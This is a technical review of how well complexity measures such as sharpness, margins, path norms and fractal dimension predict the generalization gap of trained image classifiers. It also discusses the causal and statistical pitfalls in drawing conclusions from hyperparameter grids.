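An image's margin is positive when the network classifies the image correctly. A network with a large margin on an image should also classify similar images correctly. Jiang and colleagues summarized each network by γ, the 10th percentile of its margins over the training images, and used 1/γ² as the complexity measure. Raw margins have a weakness because doubling the weights of the last layer doubles every margin without changing any classification.

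### The rescaling objection

In 2017, Laurent Dinh and colleagues showed that raw sharpness can change while the function that the network computes does not. The simplest example has one weight in each of two layers:

f(x) = b × max(0, a × x)

Multiplying a by 10 and dividing b by 10 leaves f(x) the same for every input. Suppose the only training example is x = 1 with a target of 1, and the loss is ½(f(1) − 1)². Any positive a and b with ab = 1 fit it exactly. At such a point the Hessian is

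| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | b² | ab |
| **b** | ab | a² |

and its largest eigenvalue is a² + b². For a = b = 1, the sharpness is 2. For a = 10 and b = 0.1, it is 100.01. The two networks give identical answers to every possible input, so they have exactly the same generalization gap, although one is 50 times as sharp.

The sum of squared weights is also a² + b² here, so it changes just as much. The path norm, a²b², is 1 in both networks. Relative sharpness doesn't change either. Increasing both weights by 10% raises the output by 21% in either network. In contrast, adding 0.1 to both weights raises the output at x = 1 from 1 to 1.21 in the first network and to 2.02 in the second.

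Rescaling also matters in real networks. Jiang and colleagues merged each batch normalization layer into the preceding layer before computing any measure, because the scale of weights that feed a normalization layer is arbitrary. Balsubramani (2026), in *Exact information accounting for SGD methods*, rescaled a trained wide residual network without changing its function, which shifted a flatness measure computed from the Hessian's 32 leading eigenvalues by up to 99 units. The measure's total spread across 12 networks trained with different optimizers was 241 units.

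The objection rules out raw sharpness by itself as a cause of the gap. Sharpness may still be useful for comparing networks from similar training runs, since training doesn't choose the scales of the layers arbitrarily.

### Scores for each hyperparameter

The table gives controlled scores for several measures on CIFAR-10. A positive score means that networks with a higher value of the measure tended to have a larger generalization gap, as theory predicts.

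| Measure | Batch size | Dropout | Learning rate | Average over all seven hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative worst-case sharpness, 1/α′² | 0.570 | 0.148 | 0.762 | 0.516 |
| Absolute worst-case sharpness, 1/α² | 0.532 | −0.326 | 0.711 | 0.406 |
| Gradient variance at the end of training | 0.452 | 0.119 | 0.427 | 0.292 |
| Path norm | 0.252 | 0.270 | 0.049 | 0.311 |
| Sum of squared weights | 0.236 | −0.516 | 0.174 | 0.052 |
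| Distance from initialization | −0.317 | −0.833 | −0.718 | −0.341 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.464 | −0.724 | −0.722 | −0.482 |

Relative sharpness did best, with an average score slightly above the 0.487 of an oracle that adds 2 points of noise to the true gaps. Among pairs of networks that differed only in learning rate, the sharper network had the larger generalization gap 88% of the time, and the network with the lower learning rate had the larger gap about as often. Among pairs that differed only in batch size, the sharper network had the larger gap 79% of the time.

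Among pairs of networks that differed only in dropout, this measure put only 57% in the right order by generalization gap, not much better than chance. The dropout rate itself put 98% of those pairs in the right order, so this measure mostly fails to capture how dropout shrinks the gap. Absolute sharpness did worse, as the sharper network in a pair more often had the smaller gap.

The pattern was stable over five repeats of the grid, with average scores for relative sharpness of 0.580 for batch size, 0.138 for dropout and 0.754 for learning rate. On SVHN the scores were 0.455, 0.325 and 0.665, so relative sharpness was still weakest for dropout, but by a smaller margin. The scores also depend on how far training has gone. When Jiang and colleagues evaluated the CIFAR-10 networks at a training loss of 0.1 instead of 0.01, the score fell to 0.213 for batch size and 0.446 for learning rate.

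The paper's main results list values for the margin measure of 0.312 for batch size, −0.593 for dropout and 0.234 for learning rate, but the appendix lists the same numbers with every sign reversed. In both versions, dropout has the opposite sign to the other two, so the raw margin can't explain all three effects.

### Dropout enlarges the weights and shrinks the gap

The dropout results contradict the norm-based theories most clearly. Among pairs of networks that differed only in dropout, the network that ended further from its starting weights had the smaller gap in 92% of pairs, and the network with the larger sum of squared weights had the smaller gap in 76%. Since more dropout nearly always went with a smaller gap, it must usually have gone with larger weights too. Jiang and colleagues say only that dropout may be partly responsible for the growth in the weights.

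One likely reason is that networks with more dropout train for longer. In 93% of the same pairs, the network with the smaller gap needed more steps to reach a training loss of 0.1, and more steps give the weights more time to move. A second possible reason is that a network can reduce the extra training loss from dropout by making more confident predictions, which it can do by enlarging its weights.

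The learning rate causes the same problem for distance from initialization. In 86% of pairs that differed only in learning rate, the network that had moved further had the smaller gap. Weight decay could produce such a result, because it pulls the weights toward zero and away from their starting values. But Jiang and colleagues still found that a longer distance went with a smaller gap in networks trained without weight decay.

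A small weight norm therefore can't be the common reason why dropout, higher learning rates and smaller batches shrink the gap. Low relative sharpness is a reasonable candidate to explain the effects of learning rate and batch size, but dropout needs another explanation, such as the less correlated hidden units described earlier.

### Predicting the gap from margins

The 2018 study by Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues, for which they built DEMOGEN, used a version of the margin that doesn't depend on the scale of the outputs. For a signal h inside the network, they estimated how far h would have to move before the score of another class j caught up with the score of the correct class y:

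distance ≈ (f_y − f_j) / ‖∇_h f_y − ∇_h f_j‖

Doubling the last layer's weights doubles both the numerator and the denominator of this fraction, so the distance stays the same. They also divided each distance by the spread of the signals in the layer where it was measured, which removes that layer's scale. They measured these distances at the input and at several hidden layers, and summarized the distances at each by a few numbers, such as the median and quartiles. They then fitted a linear regression that predicts the gap from the logarithms of these numbers.

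On the plain CIFAR-10 networks, the regression reached an adjusted R² of 0.94, meaning it accounted for about 94% of the variation in the gap after a correction for the number of inputs. This is an impressive fit, but the coefficients came from networks whose test accuracies the researchers already knew. Using the method on a new kind of network requires first training a collection of similar ones and measuring their gaps, whereas a measure such as 1/α′² has no fitted coefficients.

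The fit also doesn't show that larger margins cause smaller gaps. Jiang and colleagues later pointed out that the 2018 networks never varied in depth. Many of the small gaps in DEMOGEN reflect a poor fit to the training images, which also changes the margins. A regression can use this link between margins and gaps, with whatever sign works best, without explaining why some well-trained networks generalize better than others.

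### Sharpness across batch sizes, seeds and optimizers

Balsubramani measured sharpness as the largest Hessian eigenvalue, and the gap as test loss minus training loss. The networks trained on CIFAR-10 with random crops and flips, mostly for 200 epochs:

| Network | Trained with | Sharpness | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-layer ResNet | batch size 32 | 94 | 0.229 |
| 20-layer ResNet | batch size 8,192 | 613 | 0.399 |
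| Wide ResNet | batch size 128 | 9.3 | 0.180 |
| Wide ResNet | batch size 8,192 | 19.0 | 0.306 |
| Wide ResNets, three sweeps | SGD with momentum, or Adam | 9 to 103 | 0.18 to 0.32 |
| Wide ResNets, three sweeps | Lion | 0.6 to 1.7 | 0.52 to 0.58 |

In both networks, the larger batch gave a sharper solution and a larger loss gap, which agrees with the 2019 grid. For the wide network, Balsubramani raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, so the large-batch run had eight times the learning rate and an eighth of the noise ratio. A higher learning rate lowers the stability limit on sharpness and should, if anything, favor flatter solutions. The weaker gradient noise is therefore a more likely reason that the large-batch solution was sharper.

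Sharpness is not comparable across architectures. The wide network trained with the large batch had a sharpness of 19 and a loss gap of 0.306, while the ResNet trained with the small batch had five times the sharpness but a smaller loss gap.

Among 20 copies of the ResNet that differed only in their random seed, sharpness and the gap were uncorrelated. This is limited evidence against sharpness because the gap varied little, with a standard deviation of only 2.5% of its mean. The number of misclassified test images varied by about 16 out of 10,000, less than the roughly 26 expected from the random choice of test images alone. With 20 runs, the statistical test would also have missed many moderate correlations.

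The comparison of optimizers is a more serious problem. Lion, an optimizer that uses only the sign of each weight's averaged gradient, gave by far the flattest solutions and the largest loss gaps. However, it misclassified no more test images than Adam did.

Balsubramani attributes Lion's flatness to its very low training loss. For one image, the curvature of cross-entropy with respect to the network's outputs is 1 − Σ p_k², where p_k is the predicted probability of class k. If the network gives 99% to the correct class and 1% to one other, this is about 0.02, and the loss on that image is about 0.01. Both approach zero as the network grows more confident in the correct class. Lion's networks had training losses between 0.000006 and 0.00035, against about 0.001 for SGD with momentum and 0.003 to 0.004 for Adam. Across optimizers, then, sharpness largely measured how closely a network fitted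 its training images. In the wide network, training loss hardly differed between batch sizes, so this explanation doesn't apply there.

In a separate study that trained the ResNet for only 50 epochs, SGD without momentum gave the sharpest solutions, with a sharpness of 960 to 1,097 against 158 to 202 for the other optimizers, and the smallest loss gap. But it also had the highest test error, 11.5%, which momentum lowered to about 9.1%. Its small gap probably reflects a poorer fit to the training images. The result is evidence against sharpness as a predictor of the loss gap, but not as a predictor of test error.

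### Path norms that reverse direction

The path norm avoids the rescaling problem between neighbouring layers, yet small changes to training can still reverse its behavior. In *Position*, Shuofeng Zhang and Ard Louis trained a 50-layer residual network on between 100 and 50,000 Fashion-MNIST images, and changed either the optimizer or the learning rate:

- With SGD with momentum at a rate of 0.01, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew.
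- With Adam at 0.01, it was around 0.1 for small training sets and didn't move in one consistent direction.
- With Adam at 0.001, it started between 100,000 and a million, then fell by a factor of about 10,000.

Test error fell similarly in all three cases as the training set grew. Someone who relied on the path norm would therefore reach a different conclusion about the effect of more data under each recipe.

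The path norm also followed opposite trends under Adam with learning rates of 0.01 and 0.001 when Zhang and Louis corrupted more of the labels in a set of 10,000 images. It kept changing after the networks had reached 100% training accuracy, declining slowly with SGD and rising about a hundredfold with Adam at 0.01. Zhang and Louis suggest that larger outputs keep lowering the cross-entropy loss after a network has fitted its data, and that Adam amplifies the growth in outputs more than SGD does.

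Normalization makes the problem worse. Li and Arora proved that, for a network whose output doesn't depend on the scale of its weights, training with a fixed learning rate and weight decay is equivalent to training with an exponentially growing learning rate and a suitable weight decay schedule. Both versions compute the same function at every step, but the second can have weights that are orders of magnitude larger. Any measure that depends on the size of the weights can therefore differ enormously between two networks that make the same predictions.

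These experiments used one network and mostly one easy dataset, but they agree with the 2019 grid. There, the path norm scored 0.049 for learning rate, which means it ordered only 52% of pairs correctly.

Measures that combine weight size with flatness were less sensitive to such changes. However, one of them, which uses the ratio ‖w‖²/σ² from the bound above, took almost the same values on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, although the test errors were very different. Zhang and Louis had more success with a bound that depends on how likely a network with random weights is to fit the training data. It ranked the three datasets correctly and tracked the effect of more data. But by design, it doesn't depend on the optimizer or the learning rate, so it can't explain why they change the gap.

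### Fractal dimension

A constant learning rate keeps the weights moving after a network has fitted its data. In some theories, the generalization gap is related to the fractal dimension of the path the weights take, and a lower dimension should go with a smaller gap. A smooth path has a dimension of 1, and a path that fills more of the space around it has a higher dimension.

To estimate the dimension D, researchers take n points from the path and connect them with the shortest possible tree. The tree's total length grows roughly in proportion to n^(1 − 1/D), so D is 2 if the length grows with the square root of n. The distance between two points can be the ordinary distance between their weights or the average difference between their losses on each training image.

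Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, trained networks with six learning rates and six batch sizes, and recorded 5,000 further steps after each converged. For a seven-layer fully connected network on MNIST, the rank correlation between the fractal dimension and the generalization gap was 0.78 when the dimension was computed with the ordinary distance and 0.88 with the loss-based distance. But the noise ratio, which a researcher knows before training starts, had a correlation of −0.98 with the gap. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.85 for the dimension computed with the ordinary distance and −0.31, which is the wrong sign, for the loss-based one.

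Tan and colleagues tested whether the dimension helps predict the generalization gap once the hyperparameters are known. At each batch size, they removed the part of both the dimension and the gap that the learning rate could predict. For a five-layer network on MNIST, a clear correlation with the ordinary dimension remained only at the smallest batch size, 32. The loss-based dimension did better, and for the seven-layer network it stayed positively correlated with the gap at all six batch sizes. A separate test of whether the dimension and the gap are independent at a given learning rate found no significant link in 20 of 24 MNIST cases.

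On a dataset of house prices, the same test found a link in 20 of 24 cases. At larger batch sizes, though, the remaining correlation with the loss-based dimension was mostly negative, meaning a higher dimension went with a smaller generalization gap. Predicting prices is also a different task from classifying images.

Tan and colleagues also produced networks that generalize badly, by training them on random labels before the true ones. In two of the image experiments, these networks had a lower dimension than ordinary ones despite their larger gaps. In a third, on CIFAR-10, they had a higher dimension, as the theory predicts. Tan and colleagues could not find a pattern that separates the successes from the failures. Their networks had no dropout, weight decay or batch normalization, and the learning rate was constant, so the results do not show how well the measure would work under ordinary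 training recipes.

### The best case for flatness

Defenders of flatness can argue that its critics often test the wrong version of it. In the two-layer example, rescaling changes raw sharpness but not relative sharpness. Relative sharpness also had the best average score of the more than 40 measures in the 2019 grid, and its score was positive for all seven hyperparameters, including dropout. Zhang and Louis acknowledge that normalized forms of sharpness correlate more reliably with generalization than raw curvature, but reply that even improved measures can change direction after small changes to training, and that researchers should report how stable their measures are.

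The optimizer results are also weaker evidence against the flatness theory than they first appear. Balsubramani calculated nine correlations between flatness measures and the loss gap across optimizers in wide residual networks. Without Lion, eight of the nine have the sign that the theory predicts. With Lion included and test error in place of the loss gap, eight of the nine also have the predicted sign, although all of these correlations are weak enough to be due to chance.

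Another option is to measure the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs, which does not change when the weights are rescaled. At a batch size of 32, this sharpness had a correlation of about 0.6 with the loss gap across 15 runs with three optimizers. At a batch size of 8,192, the correlation was between −0.60 and −0.76. But those runs had stopped after 50 epochs with training losses of 0.62 to 1.28, still far from fitting the training data, so a theory about solutions that fit the data hardly applies to them.

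The strongest argument that flatness improves generalization comes from experiments that change sharpness on purpose. Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method from 2020, moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favors solutions where nearby weights also have a low loss, and it typically improves test accuracy. This is better evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't prove that flatness causes the improvement, because the method changes the whole course of training. Balsubramani notes that lower curvature alone doesn't account for the benefit of one variant.

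Theory supports flatness as an explanation for generalization in some settings and contradicts it in others. Researchers have proved that SGD trained on labels with fresh random noise behaves as if the training loss included a penalty on sharp solutions. Others have constructed convex problems in which some flat solutions generalize badly while sharp ones generalize as well as possible. Flatness therefore does not guarantee a small gap in general, although these problems are very different from image classification.

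## What correlations across trained models can say about causes

Researchers can learn from a grid of trained models whether changing a hyperparameter changes the generalization gap, because they set its value themselves and keep the other settings the same. They can't learn from the grid alone how the change comes about. Dropout, for instance, changes the number of training steps, the size of the weights and the correlations between units, and any of these could account for the smaller gap. Findings about whether the gap changes are also limited to the ranges, datasets and stopping rule used in the grid.

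### Two causal questions

More dropout shrank the generalization gap in 98% of matched pairs in the 2019 grid. This is causal evidence, because Jiang and colleagues combined every dropout rate with every combination of the other six settings, so nothing about a network could influence which rate it got. A survey of published classifiers would be much weaker evidence, since people tend to use more dropout on networks that already overfit. In a full grid, the only other differences between matched networks are random ones in the starting weights and the order of the images, and these average out over hundreds of groups.

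How does dropout shrink the gap? The grid is much less help here. Suppose a complexity measure goes up and down with the gap across the grid. Jiang and colleagues drew two causal graphs that would both produce this pattern:

- hyperparameter → measure → gap
- measure ← hyperparameter → gap

If someone changed the measure directly while holding the hyperparameter fixed, the gap would change in the top graph but not in the bottom one. A grid contains no such experiment, because its measures change only when a hyperparameter or the random seed does.

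It is easy to build a measure that fits the bottom graph. If networks with different batch sizes train for the same number of epochs, batch size determines the number of steps. The number of steps then predicts the gap exactly as well as batch size does, even if it has no effect on generalization.

A measure's failure to track the generalization gap is more informative than its success, which only leaves the measure as a possible cause. Relative sharpness put only 57% of the dropout pairs in the right order, so dropout probably doesn't work mainly by changing relative sharpness, unless a second effect partly cancels that one.

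### The conditional mutual information test

Jiang and colleagues tried to tell the two graphs apart with a test based on an algorithm for building causal graphs from data, which Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl published in 1991. If a measure correlates with the gap only because both depend on the learning rate, then the measure should not help predict the gap once the learning rate is known.

For two networks, let V_μ be +1 if the first has the higher value of the measure and −1 otherwise, and let V_g be the same for the gap. Let U be the values of some chosen hyperparameters in the two networks. The conditional mutual information is

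I(V_μ; V_g | U) = Σ_u p(u) Σ p(V_μ, V_g | u) × log [ p(V_μ, V_g | u) / (p(V_μ | u) × p(V_g | u)) ]

where the inner sum runs over the four combinations of signs. If the two signs are independent once U is known, the fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the measure adds nothing. Jiang and colleagues divide the result by the uncertainty about V_g that remains when U is known, which gives a share between 0 and 1. They repeat this for every choice of up to two hyperparameters and keep the lowest share as the measure's score.

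Suppose a measure ranks networks by dropout rate and breaks ties at random, and dropout alone decides which network has the larger gap whenever the rates differ. If half of all pairs have different rates, the measure is right in all of those and in half of the others, or 75% overall. This gives about 0.19 bits of information about which network has the larger gap. Once the dropout rates are known, the measure adds no information, because it repeats the rates in half of the pairs and is random in the rest, so its score is 0.

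| Measure, CIFAR-10 grid | Share with no hyperparameter known | Lowest share with two known |
|---|---|---|
| Relative worst-case sharpness | 0.174 | 0.054 |
| Spectral norms combined with distance from initialization | 0.254 | 0.056 |
| Number of weights | 0.020 | 0.000 |
| True gap plus 5 points of noise | 0.152 | 0.050 |
| True gap plus 2 points of noise | 0.413 | 0.164 |

The test works as intended on the number of weights, which depth and width completely determine. In the same test, relative sharpness scores about as well as a copy of the true gap with 5 points of noise added, which is respectable for a measure that doesn't use test images.

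Two rows show that a high score doesn't prove a measure causes the gap. The spectral measure scores slightly higher than relative sharpness even though its larger values go with smaller gaps, since the test ignores direction. When the noise is 2 points, the noisy copy of the gap scores three times as high as any real measure in the table, but it can't cause the gap because Jiang and colleagues computed it from the gap. The test detects information about the gap, and an effect of the gap, or a side effect of its true cause, can carry as much of that information as the cause does.

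For this test, Jiang and colleagues also assume that hyperparameters affect the gap only through some measure, and that one true measure could fully explain generalization. If dropout works partly by making units less correlated and partly by lengthening training, neither a measure of correlation nor a measure of training length would satisfy this assumption on its own.

Conditioning on at most two hyperparameters is a further weakness. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) point out in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that if three or more hyperparameters each affect both the measure and the gap, the ones that aren't fixed can still create a correlation. A measure that added up the dropout rate, the learning rate and the weight decay would therefore pass the test. Conditioning on all seven doesn't work either, because with one network per combination, the hyperparameters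 fully determine the order of the gaps and every measure scores zero. Several runs per combination would leave some variation to explain.

The same calculation shows that knowing one hyperparameter helps little in predicting which of two networks picked at random from the grid has the larger generalization gap. The uncertainty is one bit with no knowledge of the hyperparameters, 0.84 bits given both dropout rates, 0.93 given both learning rates, and 0.98 given both batch sizes. Batch size predicts the order correctly in 83% of matched pairs, but its effect is nearly hidden by the effects of the other six settings when they also vary.

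### What the stopping rule lets through

If every run lasts the same number of epochs, networks that learn faster end with a lower training loss. Jiang and colleagues noticed that the training loss can then predict the generalization gap very well, so a complexity measure that merely reflects the loss also appears to predict the gap well. They therefore stopped training each network when its training loss reached 0.01.

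Part of the problem remained. The small leftover differences in final loss have a rank correlation with the gap of 0.440 among networks that differ only in batch size and −0.402 among those that differ only in dropout. Final loss, which the researchers meant to hold constant, therefore predicted the effect of batch size better than the true gap with 2 points of noise added, which scored only 0.380.

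Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, similarly found that in several groups of PGDL networks with the same number of layers, the networks closest to 100% training accuracy had the lowest test accuracy. Regularization could explain this if it leaves a few training images misclassified while improving accuracy on new ones.

When training stops at a target loss, networks with more dropout usually need more steps to reach it, so the measured effect of dropout includes any effect of the extra steps. Measuring the effect of dropout at a fixed training length requires a different experiment, which may give a different result.

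### A toy grid with missing runs

Some runs never reach the target loss, and researchers usually discard them. The remaining grid is no longer balanced. Here is an invented example with eight runs, in which dropout always lowers the gap by exactly 2 points:

| Width | Learning rate | Gap without dropout | Gap with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | low | 20 | 18 (misses the target) |
| Narrow | high | 18 | 16 (misses the target) |
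| Wide | low | 14 | 12 |
| Wide | high | 12 | 10 |
| Average, all runs | | 16 | 14 |
| Average, runs that reach the target | | 16 | 11 |

Narrow networks have less capacity to fit their data, so they fail when dropout makes the task harder. Discarding the two failed runs makes the effect of dropout look like 5 points. Comparing only complete pairs gives the correct 2 points, but only for wide networks, so we can't tell from the remaining runs whether dropout has any effect on narrow ones.

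The size of this problem varies a lot between studies. Fewer than 5% of the 2019 networks missed the target, and Dziugaite and colleagues discarded 300 of 10,000. Bell and colleagues lost more than half of their runs. They used a statistical model to predict the missing results from neighbouring settings, so parts of the plateau in test accuracy that they found are based on few trained networks.

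### Simpson's paradox

A trend across a whole collection can vanish or reverse inside each of the groups that make it up, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Four imaginary networks are enough to produce it:

| Layers | Size of weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 80% |
| 4 | 6 | 82% |
| 12 | 2 | 90% |
| 12 | 3 | 92% |

Among the four networks, the one with larger weights has lower accuracy in four of the six pairs. But when two networks have the same depth, the one with larger weights always has higher accuracy. The overall trend arises because depth affects both weight size and accuracy.

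Martin and Mahoney found this pattern in the 54 networks trained on SVHN for PGDL Task 2. They averaged the logarithm of the squared spectral norm over each network's layers. Across all depths, networks with larger norms had lower test accuracy, as norm-based theory predicts. They then grouped the networks by depth, so that only settings such as dropout, batch size and weight decay varied within each of the four groups. Kendall's tau between the norm and test accuracy was 0.60, 0.47, 0.36 and 0.01, so larger norms went with higher test accuracy in three groups, and there was no trend in the fourth. Because these networks fit their training images almost perfectly, higher test accuracy means a smaller generalization gap.

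Their own preferred measure had the reverse problem. It uses the exponent of a power law to describe the shape of the distribution of each layer's eigenvalues, regardless of their scale. Among networks of the same depth, lower exponents went with better networks, but across depths they went with worse ones. Combining shape and scale removed the paradox in Task 2, but in Task 1, on CIFAR-10, the same combination was nearly useless within groups, with an average tau of 0.11.

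The controlled rank correlation avoids this problem for the hyperparameters in the grid, since it only compares networks that match on all the others. But splitting networks into finer groups is not always right. If dropout works partly by making training longer, comparing networks with and without dropout after the same number of steps would remove part of its effect. Martin and Mahoney say that either the overall trend or the trend within groups can be correct, depending on the question, and that statistics alone can't identify the spurious one. Identifying it requires knowing what causes what, which researchers know for the settings of a grid but usually not for the quantities inside a network.

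### Averages and worst cases

A measure can have a high average tau and still be consistently wrong in some comparisons. If it always predicts the right direction in 95 comparisons and always the wrong one in 5, its average tau is 0.90, far above the 0.516 of the best measure in the 2019 grid. But it can't be the general explanation of the gap, because in those 5 comparisons the gap always changes in the opposite direction from the prediction.

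Dziugaite and colleagues therefore looked at the worst case. They trained networks with 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, dataset and training set size, using ten random seeds for each. They define an "environment" as a pair of combinations that differ in one setting, such as networks of two and three blocks that otherwise match. Pairing each seed of one combination with each seed of the other gives 100 pairs of networks. The sign-error is the share of those pairs in which the measure predicts the wrong direction, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

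Each of the 24 measures tested had at least one environment with a sign-error of 1, meaning that it was wrong for every pair of seeds that counted. On SVHN, one bound based on weight noise made mistakes in ten of the environments where depth changed, all with very wide networks, low learning rates and only 6,250 training images. Its 16 failures when width changed all came from networks with two blocks, high learning rates and fewer than 50,000 images. These details are more useful than an average for finding a mechanism, because they suggest the conditions under which a proposed explanation fails.

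Dziugaite and colleagues also report the 90th percentile, which partly answers the objection that a single odd environment among thousands determines the worst case. Some measures do well at the 90th percentile, especially on SVHN alone. They don't claim to identify causes, but they argue that a true cause would have to hold up under every intervention, so a measure that fails under some of them is at best a partial explanation.

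### Why no measure can work everywhere

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that no bound on the test error that depends only on the training set and the trained network can be tight for every training algorithm and every source of data. The result covers networks large enough to fit every possible labeling of some set of images at least twice the size of the training set.

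A small example shows the core of the argument. Suppose we train a network on 500 images from a collection of 1,000, and it labels all 500 correctly. In one case, it also labels the other 500 correctly, so its error over the whole collection is 0. In the other case, the labels of the 500 unseen images are coin flips between two classes, so the network gets about half of them wrong and its error over the whole collection is about 25%. The training set and the network are the same in both cases, so any formula based only on them gives the same estimate. The best compromise is 12.5%, which is off by 12.5 points either way, and this is the 1/8 in the theorem.

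The same construction shows that a measure can't always rank networks correctly. If two networks both fit the training images but disagree about the unseen ones, the true labels of the unseen images could match either network's predictions. A measure that ranks the networks correctly in one case ranks them wrongly in the other.

Gastpar and colleagues show that if an algorithm learns a certain set of patterns well, nobody can estimate its error accurately for every source of data, even when the training algorithm is known. In one of their examples, with 11 classes, the algorithm's error is always either 0 or about 91%. The probability of estimating it to within 45 percentage points is at most 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a coin flip.

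The theorems cover many cases in which the labels are unrelated to the images. Labels of real photographs do depend on the images, so the theorems don't rule out a measure that works for convolutional networks trained with SGD on photographs. Gastpar and colleagues say that how far the results apply to published bounds is open to debate, and they conclude that a bound should come with explicit assumptions about the data or the algorithm. In a grid of trained models, a measure's good score therefore depends partly on the images and the training recipe, and an explanation of the score is incomplete without them.

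### Ranges, seeds and interactions

Dziugaite and colleagues modelled their networks on those of the 2019 grid but reached different conclusions about the measures. On CIFAR-10, none of their 24 measures did much better than chance on average when depth changed, whereas the path norm had scored 0.934 on depth in 2019. When the learning rate changed, norm-based measures did best in their study, whereas relative sharpness had done best in 2019. They used SGD with momentum at learning rates from 0.001 to 0.01, while the 2019 range for the same optimizer was 0.01 to 0.1. Their networks also had no dropout or weight decay.

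Which method appears better can depend on the range of learning rates tested. Bell and colleagues compared Adam and SGD with momentum by training a 16-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10 at learning rates from 0.0001 to 1. SGD gave better test accuracy over a wide band of rates from 0.001 upwards, and Adam was better below it. The learning rate accounted for about 99% of the variation in the difference between the two. A study that tested only rates on one side of 0.001 would have misleadingly found one optimizer clearly better.

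Random seeds and finite test sets make small effects hard to detect. Dziugaite and colleagues kept a pair of networks only if their generalization gaps differed by more than the uncertainty of a 10,000-image test set could plausibly explain, which is about 2 points by their formula. After this filter, only 328 of the 4,000 environments where width changed had enough pairs left. The filter is conservative, but it favors cases in which the hyperparameter matters most. Differences between batch sizes in the 2019 grid, typically roughly 1.4 points by the earlier estimate, would often fall below the threshold.

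Random variation between seeds could explain most of the pairs in which the smaller batch gave the larger gap, but only if that variation is large enough. If smaller batches always lowered the true gap by 1.4 points, and seeds added random variation with a standard deviation of 1 point to each network, single runs would come out in the right order with probability Φ(1.4/1.41), or 84%, which is close to the observed 83%. But with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, which Potgieter and colleagues measured for a VGG network with batch normalization, chance would reverse almost no pairs. The wrong pairs would then have to come from settings in which batch size has little effect or the opposite effect. Averaging the gap of each setting over the five repeats of the grid before ranking would help to decide between these explanations.

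When two hyperparameters interact, averaging over one can completely hide the effect of the other. Suppose a small batch gives 90% test accuracy with a low learning rate and 85% with a high one, and a large batch gives 85% and 90%. Averaged over the other setting, neither hyperparameter has any effect, although changing either one alone always moves accuracy by 5 points. Bell and colleagues found something close to this. On its own, the learning rate explained 3% of the variation in test accuracy that their model predicted, and batch size explained 2%. With interactions included, the shares were 19% and 15%, each with an uncertainty of about 11 points. The dataset explained 83%, but the failed runs on Tiny ImageNet inflate that share.

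### From small networks to modern image models

The 2019, PGDL and Dziugaite grids all use convolutional networks without residual connections, on images of at most 32×32 pixels. Jiang and colleagues shrank the competition's flower and pet photographs to that size. A standard 224×224 input has 49 times as many pixels. Modern image models also tend to train on far more images with heavy augmentation, and many are vision transformers, which normally use layer normalization. Layer normalization computes its statistics separately for each image, so in those transformers batch size has no effect through noisy batch statistics.

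Conclusions can fail to transfer even between datasets as similar as SVHN and CIFAR-10, which both have ten classes and 32×32-pixel images. In experiments by Dziugaite and colleagues, the path norm correctly predicted the effect of every depth change on SVHN, but it failed once they included CIFAR-10.

The evidence on hyperparameters themselves is mixed. Sadrtdinov and colleagues' learning-rate findings also held for a small vision transformer. Bell and colleagues found their plateau in three types of network, but only on the two CIFAR datasets.

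However, Taleghani and colleagues found the opposite learning-rate pattern when they trained an ImageNet-pretrained network with AdamW, and Hernández-García and König found that dropout lost nearly all its benefit once they used light augmentation. Large image models normally use pretraining, AdamW and augmentation, so for them the small grids give reasonable starting guesses about the direction of each effect, but not its size.

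### Experiments that identify a cause

The most direct way to test whether a hyperparameter acts through a proposed mechanism is to change the mechanism and leave the hyperparameter alone. Suppose the gap is 12 points with a small batch and 14 with a large one, and adding artificial gradient noise to the large-batch run brings its noise level up to that of the small-batch run. If the gap falls to 12, the noise accounts for the whole difference in that network. If it falls to 13, the noise accounts for half. Hoffer and colleagues did roughly this when they multiplied each image's gradient by a random number, but they measured only validation accuracy, so they couldn't separate the effect on the gap from the effect on training accuracy. Jin and colleagues ran a similar experiment by replacing dropout with noise that raised or lowered the weight volume, as did Doan and colleagues by penalizing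 γ/σ in batch normalization.

Such experiments are hard to interpret. Added noise also slows learning, so it changes the training loss along with the intended mechanism. Jiang and colleagues describe two more problems with adding a complexity measure to the training loss as a penalty. The penalty can make training so difficult that the measure never reaches a low value, which leaves its effect untested. Or SGD may already keep the measure low, so the penalty brings no improvement even if the measure is a real cause. A penalty that fails to shrink the gap is therefore weak evidence against a mechanism.

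The timing of an intervention also matters. Dziugaite and colleagues use the example of the support vector machine, a linear classifier with the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 for its correct class. A valid bound on its error grows with the length of that vector. Doubling the weights after training doubles the vector's length but changes no classification, so the length of the finished weights has no causal effect on the error. Removing the bias toward short vectors during training would lead to a different boundary and could well change the error. Similarly, rescaling a finished network tests something different from training it in a way that favors flat solutions, and only the training experiment bears on why some hyperparameters lead to better generalization.

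Retuning all other settings at each value of a hyperparameter shows whether its effect depends on those settings. In a grid, batch sizes of 32 and 128 share the same list of learning rates, which may suit one better than the other. With retuning, each batch size gets its own best learning rate, schedule and regularization. If the difference between batch sizes then disappears, as it mostly did in the retuned large-batch studies, other settings can compensate for batch size, though batch size may still have had an effect when those settings were fixed.

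Both sides of the comparison have to be tuned equally thoroughly. If chance alone makes runs vary by 0.5 points, the best of 10 equally good settings will look about 0.8 points better than it is, and the best of 100 about 1.25 points better. So a batch size given 100 trials can appear to beat an equally good one given 10 by almost half a point. Retraining the chosen settings with new seeds and scoring them on images not used in tuning removes this advantage. Reporting training accuracy for those final runs would also show whether retuning shrank the generalization gap or only improved the fit.
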